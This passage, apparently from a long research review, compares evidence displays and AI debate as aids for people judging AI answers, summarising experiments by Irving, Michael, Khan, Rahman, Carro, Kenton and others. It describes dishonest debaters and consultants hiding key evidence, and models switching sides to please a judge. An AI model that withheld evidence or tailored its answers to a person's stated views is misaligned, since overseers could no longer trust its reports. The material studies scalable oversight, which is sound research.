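The biggest difference is probably how often the model was wrong. In the house experiment, evidence on all three price ranges cut acceptance of wrong predictions by 20.6 points, but also cut acceptance of right ones by 6.6. The benefit outweighs the harm when half of the predictions are wrong. If people reacted to each prediction in the same way regardless of the model's overall accuracy, the formats would do equally well with a model that was right about 76% of the time. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, so by this calculation the format would have made almost no difference. The accuracy at which the formats do equally well may be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose the other wrong price range.

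The house study also differed in showing some evidence from the start, while the on-demand group had to ask for it. When Kornowicz showed the evidence automatically, people scored 0.185 without a recommendation and 0.201 with one. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the house study and not much smaller, though it could easily be due to chance. So the experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and most of the disagreement comes from the format with buttons.

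Twenty facts are harder to weigh than six, and the income question had only two possible answers. Evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence against earning less, so looking at the other answer adds nothing new. The house task had three possible prices, and people learned how the evidence for a medium price compared with the evidence for a low or high one. Miller's medical example is more like the house task because it has several possible diagnoses.

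Incentives probably don't explain the disagreement. Le and colleagues paid a £2 bonus for getting at least 9 of the 12 houses right, while Kornowicz paid up to £6 for accurate estimates about just four people, to imitate the high stakes Miller had in mind. The larger bonus should have encouraged people to use the evidence, but more than a third of the on-demand group left it unopened at least once.

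### Later tests, with experts and language models

The newest experiment to test the format directly is the word-theme study by Benk and Miller, which found no significant difference in accuracy. The AI, GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took longer per decision than those who saw only a recommendation (48.5 seconds versus 28.9), but they needed about as much evidence before saying yes as people with no AI. Recommendations lowered that threshold even when people could also explore alternative interpretations, so adding evidence to a recommendation probably won't keep the threshold where it was. Discrimination also improved most with practice among people who had no recommendation.

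Few tests have involved experts, and none closely matches the house experiment. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin-cancer tool much like Miller's example. The researchers tested only how well the tool's model classified images and left evaluation by experts for later.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians about two minutes per case to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no AI, a summary of the patient's information multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). A summary with a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time, multiplied them by 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70). The two kinds of support did not differ significantly. Clinicians who settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared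 were still right more often than those given only the summary (64% against 55%), although both groups had seen the same kind of display up to that point. Some of the apparent advantage therefore probably came from something other than the recommendation.

The summary did not sort information into points for and against. The researchers had shown physicians a mock-up that did, but several preferred another that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose their first answer before they had heard the examination findings, and so before there was a full set of evidence to weigh. Evaluative AI was not meant for people under such time pressure.

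Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, came closer to Miller's idea. They asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for fractures in 18 X-rays, first unaided and then with maps highlighting the parts of each image that supported opposing diagnoses. Experienced readers became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced readers benefited less. But everyone saw each image twice, and the second look alone might have helped. Fregosi, who also worked on the X-ray study, describes a planned follow-up in *How to Explain in XAI?* that compares two opposing diagnoses with a single recommendation. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses.

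The idea is harder to apply to language models. A simple classifier has a fixed list of facts and possible answers, so a designer can calculate a weight for each fact. A chatbot answering an open question has no such list, so designers usually replace the weights with documents or prose, like the two-sided texts in the exam and fact-checking studies.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested GPT-4's explanations on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some saw a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each. They were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0), while radiologists who saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate. When the diagnosis at the top of the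 list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong diagnosis shown alone.

This is weak evidence against showing several possibilities. The top diagnosis on the list was right in only 65% of cases, compared with 80% for the step-by-step version, and the two formats were not wrong about the same cases. The list also gave reasons for each diagnosis but none against it, and ranking the diagnoses amounts to recommending one. The result does suggest that people can fixate on the top entry of a list as easily as on a single answer.

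An advantage of documents is that the model didn't write them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a source document. Passages retrieved from the document and explanations written by a language model both made checking faster, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) let people open two source excerpts that might disagree, but it also showed them the AI's verdict, so it did not test Miller's proposal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how evidence affects people's decisions, even though many commercial chatbots already provide sources.

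Real documents can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

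Chanda and colleagues did not assign sources at random, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support in them. The numbers are also small. Still, the result resembles the one for the house that everyone priced wrongly, and these readers were specialists who had already reached the right answer on their own.

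## Two AI debaters before a human judge

The physicians who abandoned correct answers because a source seemed to support the model heard no argument against the model's answer. In a debate, a second AI has an incentive to provide one, because it wins only if the judge rejects the first AI's answer.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, not as an aid for someone checking a single answer. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. Once the model has learned to give answers that hold up against an opponent's objections, it can answer questions without a debate. The method works only if human judges usually side with the honest debater. Experiments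 that test this also show whether a debate can help a person check an AI's answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, and the other answers Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might not have thought of either fact, but she can judge each one when she hears it. She also doesn't need to hear every argument about Alaska and Bali, because each debater picks the objection it thinks is strongest. Similarly, a weak player of the board game Go can't tell whether a move is good, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

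For some mathematical questions, the claim can be proved. Suppose a debater says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25. Its opponent asks it to split the total, and it claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second count is wrong, so the opponent picks that half and asks for another split. After seven splits, the liar has to say that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that 99 is 9 times 11. She only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. For a range up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough.

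Computer scientists describe this advantage with classes of problems. On her own, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems in the class P, which can be solved quickly. If one AI offers her a proof, she can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. In the idealized case of a debate between two perfect players, she could go further and settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

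Most questions that overseers face don't split as neatly as a count of primes, and human judges make mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people's verdicts also depend on who speaks first and how the debaters phrase their arguments. Irving and colleagues also require that any evidence the debaters show the judge be genuine. For example, debating whether a coin came up heads doesn't help a judge who never sees the coin.

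### One debate, turn by turn

Michael and colleagues met this condition with quotations that the debaters could not fake. The debaters had the text of a science-fiction story, and the judge did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a question about such a story, which asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, a debate on this question might go as follows.

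The judge reads the question and both answers and, with no other information, gives each answer a 50% chance of being correct. Each debater then writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge sees a highlight on every passage that appears word for word in the story. The honest debater quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest debater quotes the same line and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives in good condition. The judge sees neither statement until both are ready, because dishonest debaters often take longer and the delay could give them away.

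She now has a genuine quotation that fits both answers. She can update her probabilities, which the debaters see, and ask them something, such as who the masters are. The dishonest debater replies with a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The honest one quotes the ship's assurance that its masters merely want to question and examine them, which doesn't sound like bounty hunters. The judge raises the right answer to 90% and either ends the debate or asks for another round. Her score is

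log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. If she continued once and finished with 90% on the right answer, she scores about −0.20. With 90% on the wrong answer, she scores about −3.37. Saying 50% and stopping immediately earns −1. The rule therefore punishes confident mistakes heavily, and it encourages her to stop when she expects little from another round.

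### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The earliest experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Readers who did not know the text answered no more accurately with the arguments than without them.

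Parrish and colleagues thought debate might need back-and-forth, so in the two-turn study they hired professional writers to attack each argument. The writers earned a bonus when a judge picked their side, and a larger one if their side was wrong. The 16 judges were the best performers in a pilot with 32 people. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. These differences were not significant. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges abstained unless they were fairly sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% to 14% with or without arguments.

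But these judges could read the passage for up to five minutes, and all of them saw the quotations the writers had selected. The study therefore tested whether argument helps judges who already have the most relevant quotations and can look for more. It did not test what happens when the debaters are their only source.

Michael and colleagues tested debate in 2023. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to debate and judge. They also used GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, and a person judged every session.

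| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Judges were more accurate with debate between people than with consultancy (p = 0.04), and these debates took fewer rounds on average (2.7 compared with 4.0). Debate between two AIs did not improve accuracy over consultancy. The researchers introduced consultancy and the AI debaters several months into the project, so the four groups also differ in who took part and how much practice they had.

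Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates, but their scores averaged −1.20, worse than the −1 they would have earned by saying 50% at the start and reading nothing. They were often very confident when they were wrong, and lost as much through those mistakes as they gained elsewhere. Only debates between people earned an average score above −1, at −0.89.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters, using the same collection of stories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates ran for three rounds, with transcripts of at most 900 words. The researchers chose 21 human judges from a group of 30, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges were right 60% of the time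 with only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories for as long as they liked scored 89% on a slightly harder set of questions.

Khan and colleagues had judges read fixed transcripts in half of their comparison and let them question the AIs in the other half. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both halves (p = 0.001 and p = 0.048), and being able to ask questions did not improve their accuracy. An overseer could therefore save time by reading a finished debate instead of taking part in one. Her confidence would also help predict whether her verdict was right. When Khan and colleagues excluded fixed-transcript verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those.

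### Why verified quotations mattered

Debate probably helped in these experiments because it gave the judge quotations he or she could trust, which a single adviser would have left out. In the earlier example of Joe Torre's ranking, a verified quotation would have shown readers which of ChatGPT's two paragraphs was right.

Several results fit this explanation. The arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, who already had the quotations. GPT-4 quoted 127 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Michael and colleagues also reviewed every human session in which the judge chose wrongly, about two dozen debates and two dozen consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the consultant hid the key evidence and the judge could not draw it out. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater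 overlooked helpful evidence in the story. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of a wrong verdict in their debates was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

The number of quotations alone doesn't explain the benefit of debate. Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than human debaters, but their judges did worse, because a consultant defending the wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the one line that matters. Neither study showed judges the quotations without the arguments, so nobody knows how much the arguments contributed.

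Quotations also can't prove that something is missing from a text. The honest debater can say that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but can't quote a passage that shows this. The judge has to reason that if the story did mention them, the other debater would have quoted it. She can't reason this way with a consultant, who has no opponent.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Verified evidence is often harder to supply outside reading comprehension. A short story contains everything relevant to a question about it, but a medical question may depend on hundreds of papers that disagree.

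### Debates about claims on which people already have a view

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no opinion because the questions were about a story they hadn't read. Overseers often do have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with strong ones. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68, half with mainstream views and half skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims such as "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19."

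The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes, with three rounds in which judges could ask questions. The AIs cited web pages, but the researchers had deliberately included misinformation sites for the side that needed them, so a citation, unlike a highlighted quotation from a story, did not guarantee that a statement was true.

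| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy (p < 0.01). The advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs, which was significant, and 4.7 points for skeptics, which was not (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups' advantages was not significant either (p = 0.13). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helps mainstream judges most. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. When a judge started with the right answer and the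 consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their minds in about 60% of sessions and skeptics in about 39%, perhaps because people who distrust official advice also distrust chatbots.

Debate also made the judges' stated probabilities more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. After consultancy, the judges' score rose from 0.266 to 0.335.

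All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful, which may account for part of the 10 points. They did not know much more about the claims, since the starting scores were similar. The latest version of the paper adds 184 claims about climate change, but only AI judges assessed them, so the human results still cover a single topic.

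Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. Their participants judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or that it only funded research and then gave up (false). They stated their confidence, either read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. Nobody judged more than one session.

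Accuracy rose significantly with debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and fell slightly with consultancy. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, so those answers can serve as a check on the debate result.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
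| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, before talking with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, before talking with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

### How much of the gain came from debate

The main debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. A group that starts unusually low tends to do better on a second try even if nothing in between helped, an effect called regression to the mean. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and guessed again, their score would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the 16-point gain. Their final score of 57.6% is not significantly above 50% (p is about 0.17).

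People evidently learned something from the debates, because regression alone can't explain how they changed their answers. People who switch at random give up right answers as readily as wrong ones. In the main debate group, 23 people switched. If they had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, and accuracy would have risen only to about 46%. Instead, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 away from it, which would rarely happen by chance (p is about 0.01).

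The two groups that went on to a discussion give a more believable estimate of how much the debate helped than 16 points, because they started almost exactly at 50% and regression to the mean should hardly affect them. Their combined accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.1% after the debate (p is about 0.03). That gain of about 8 points is close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.25), and the data are consistent with debate scoring anywhere from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. When all 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again are included, the gap is about 10 points and still not significant (p ≈ 0.11). Comparing changes in score instead of final scores favors debate more strongly (p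 ≈ 0.03), but this method counts the debate group's low starting score in its favor. The consultancy group also had a smaller share of people with a false general belief (40%, compared with 49% in the debate group).

In both experiments, debate did better than consultancy because people abandoned right answers less often. Across Carro and colleagues' three debate groups, people abandoned 16% of their right answers, compared with 44% in the consultancy group, though they also corrected slightly fewer of their wrong answers (35% compared with 41%). Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions with either format.

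This pattern arises in large part because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, a consultant assigned the right answer raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and one assigned the wrong answer lowered it from about 61% to 37%. Accuracy with debate was 70%. Debate therefore protects people against an adviser that is as likely to mislead them as to help them, but such an adviser is a weak baseline. A single adviser that was right often enough would lead to higher accuracy than debate.

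Both experiments also lack a group that reconsidered its answers without reading a debate, or one that read a neutral summary of the facts. Some people might correct their answers after reading anything informative about supersonic aircraft. Together, the two copies of Claude wrote up to 600 words per debate, and much of that was ordinary background, such as when Concorde entered service.

In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether what people learned would carry over to a related question. After reading the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, a person might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this group were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who judged the debated statement itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the score was not significantly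 better than chance, and people had answered a different question beforehand, so their improvement can't be measured directly.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 with debate and from 57 to 73 with consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve average accuracy. An overseer may therefore become more confident after questioning a single AI without becoming more accurate.

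Judges' confidence after a debate was more useful. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 were accurate 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments in the analysis. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just over a quarter of the judgments met it. An organization could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but about one in four of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

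Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate helped groups judge more accurately. They formed 72 hypothetical groups of three from people who had read the same debate separately, and counted the majority's choice as the group's verdict. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

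Some of this is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote of three independent people is right 65% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, and 43% of the time if each has a 45% chance. Voting pushes a group's accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction its members already lean. People leaned slightly toward the wrong answer before the debates and toward the right one afterward, so voting made the groups look worse at the start and better at the end. The jump of nearly 20 points in group accuracy therefore exaggerates how much debate helped each person, but the groups' final 62.5% is a real improvement on a typical individual's accuracy. Voting takes three people's time, and it won't help when a debate misleads most of its readers.

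Discussing the debate did not help people judge more accurately. In the discussion condition, groups of two to four people chatted for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other people discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. In the management experiments, assigned conflict helped groups whose members held different pieces of information. Here everyone had read the same debate, so they had little new to tell each other.

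### Human judges and AI judges

The same debates gave mixed results when AI models judged them. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three small open models also got worse, one of them significantly. Taking a majority vote among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not reliably help.

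Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger AI judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debates and could still be talked out of right answers. The human participants started near 50% accuracy and had much more to learn. This would also explain why human judges gained most when the debaters had read a story and the judges had not. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 84% with Michael and colleagues' human debaters, and from 60% to 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. An overseer who already knows a subject well may be more like the AI judges, but none of these experiments tested debate on human experts in the subject.

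## Assigned sides and chosen sides

In most debate experiments, researchers decide what each AI will argue. A model that would pick option A for the integral may have to defend option B. This guarantees that exactly one side of every debate is right, but it differs from ordinary use, where an AI that gives a wrong answer has usually made a mistake and is defending its own answer.

Forcing a model to defend an answer it would not give can distort the results in either direction. If it argues badly, the judge rejects the answer easily, and the experiment overstates how well she would catch a mistake the model actually made. If it argues persuasively, she accepts wrong answers that no AI would otherwise have defended. One alternative is *open consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway. In another, one model, the proposer, defends its own answer, and a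 second, the critic, decides whether to object.

Researchers have tested these alternatives almost entirely on AI judges. When Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to people and to AI models, the people benefited and most of the models did not. Experiments with AI judges can therefore show ways a format fails, but not how often it would fail with people.

### An adviser that argues for its own answer

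*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned and open versions of debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, from reading comprehension to mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged. With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judges answer alone.

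For the open versions, the researchers reused sessions they had already run, keeping those in which the consultant happened to be assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In *open debate*, one debater also defended the answer it would have chosen, but the other still had to oppose it.

Judges sided with the adviser more often when it had no opponent. This helped slightly when the adviser was right and did a lot of harm when it was wrong. Overall, judges were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and often less accurate. Debate can lower accuracy even when it helps a judge catch more mistakes. In an invented example, an adviser is right on 84 questions out of 100. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 80 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the 16 wrong ones, so 82 verdicts are correct.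 With an opponent, she accepts 71 and rejects 7, so 78 are correct. People showed the same trade-off in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where also reading a case for the opposite verdict helped them when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

Judges also had more trouble with wrong answers that the consultant would have chosen than with wrong answers the researchers assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a model's own mistakes tend to be on hard questions, while assigned wrong answers are spread across easy and hard ones. The same should be true for people, since answers to easy questions are easier for anyone to check. If so, experiments that assign a consultant the wrong answer half the time make people look better at catching an AI's mistakes than they are.

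### Models that defend wrong answers badly

A model's arguments can also reveal that it was assigned the wrong answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with human judges at New York University. Five people who couldn't program saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and picked the output they thought was correct after a debate or a consultancy. With GPT-4 Turbo, they were right in all 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates. With harder code and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 9 of 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates.

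One piece of code counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so the right answer for the text "Hello world" was 0. A consultant assigned to defend 1 told the judge about the code's "broader, metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". In one debate, a debater called its own answer implausible. Claude refused to argue if its instructions implied misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched from its assigned answer to the right one.

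The pilots are far too small to compare debate with consultancy, and the researchers dropped the project because the models were not persuasive enough when wrong. People can evidently recognize some nonsense that a model was told to produce, even in a subject they don't know. This is little evidence that they can recognize ordinary mistakes, which a model can support with the same reasoning that led to them. Newer models may also be more persuasive when wrong, since the six current models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued about equally strongly for either side of contested questions.

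### Arguing for a belief and against it

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue better for their own opinions. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that each of four models answered consistently when the researchers repeated and reworded the question. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated each other from both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

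All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's belief, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate text, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

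The models may have been more persuasive when arguing for their own answers simply because the judge already favored the same answers. One question was whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. The models' own answer was no, and a judge trained on similar text would probably agree however well the other side argued. In one type of debate, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed.

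This experiment had no human judges and no right answers, so it can't show whether sincere arguments lead people to the truth. But it gives an overseer a reason not to choose the better-written case, which may be the one the model would reject.

A model that can choose its side may still not choose the one it believes. Before some sessions, Carro and colleagues described to the model a judge whose personality conflicted with its belief, then asked which side it would defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Switching made sense because their goal was to persuade, but an AI adviser could also switch to a person's side when she mentions her opinion.

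### The advantage of speaking second

Debaters can write their statements for each round at the same time, or take turns so that the second can reply to the first. Carro and colleagues tried both. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack, and its opponent can't answer its last statement.

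Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two arrangements. Both results can be true if, for example, a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. Her average is 70%, the same as an unbiased judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. Randomizing the order therefore keeps the bias from changing the average in an experiment, but it doesn't protect a person who reads a single debate. Liu and colleagues found that speaking order affects people's verdicts too, so simultaneous statements seem safer, although one still has to appear first on the screen.

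### When both sides are wrong

If two AIs each work out their own answer, both can be wrong. One might choose option B for the integral and the other option C when neither is correct, and an overseer who picks the better argument will then accept a wrong answer.

Elasky and Nakasako tested this in February 2026 with programming tasks and with puzzles that require inferring a rule from colored grids. Two copies of a model each wrote a solution and then debated. A weaker model acted as judge and could accept both solutions, one or neither. For comparison, judges also saw the solutions with arguments from two advisers who did not reply to each other, or with no arguments.

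The worst result came from the programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as debater and the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions with no arguments, 39% with separate arguments, and 90% with a debate. Most of the damage came from rounds in which both solutions were wrong. In those rounds, the judge was right 62% of the time with separate arguments and only 11% of the time with a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

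This was an extreme case, but debate did poorly in general. It was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well with only the solutions as with arguments added. The debates did often expose ambiguous instructions and faulty tests in the programming tasks, a benefit that the accuracy scores didn't measure.

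It isn't known whether people would make the same mistake, because the debate experiments with human judges always included one right answer. Presenting two rival answers does suggest that one is right. Letting people reject both may not prevent the mistake, since the AI judge had that option and seldom used it when it should have.

### A critic that is free to agree

If the only question is whether one particular answer is right, two opposing sides can't both be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky and Nakasako wrote with Naman Goyal in May 2026, uses this format. The proposer writes a solution and defends it. The critic decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. The judge then accepts or rejects the solution.

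An objection means more when the critic could have agreed. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the critic objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds after an objection = 3 × 0.10/0.80 = 0.375, or a 27% chance that the answer is right;

odds after agreement = 3 × 0.90/0.20 = 13.5, or a 93% chance.

If the critic always objected, its objection alone would leave the chance at 75%. But when a critic that can choose its side misses a mistake, its agreement makes the judge more confident in a wrong answer.

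The paper scores judges by *macro-F1*, which, like Zhu and colleagues' score, gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. For each group of answers,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the group, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Accepting every answer from an AI that is right 74% of the time earns only 0.43.

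The table compares debate with open consultancy. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was correct. They show the share of those transcripts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
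| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. The gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, and for the first pairing it fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

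Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Kenton and colleagues' review of 12 failed debates on logic puzzles suggests a good objection isn't enough. In 11 of the debates, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw the judge missed.

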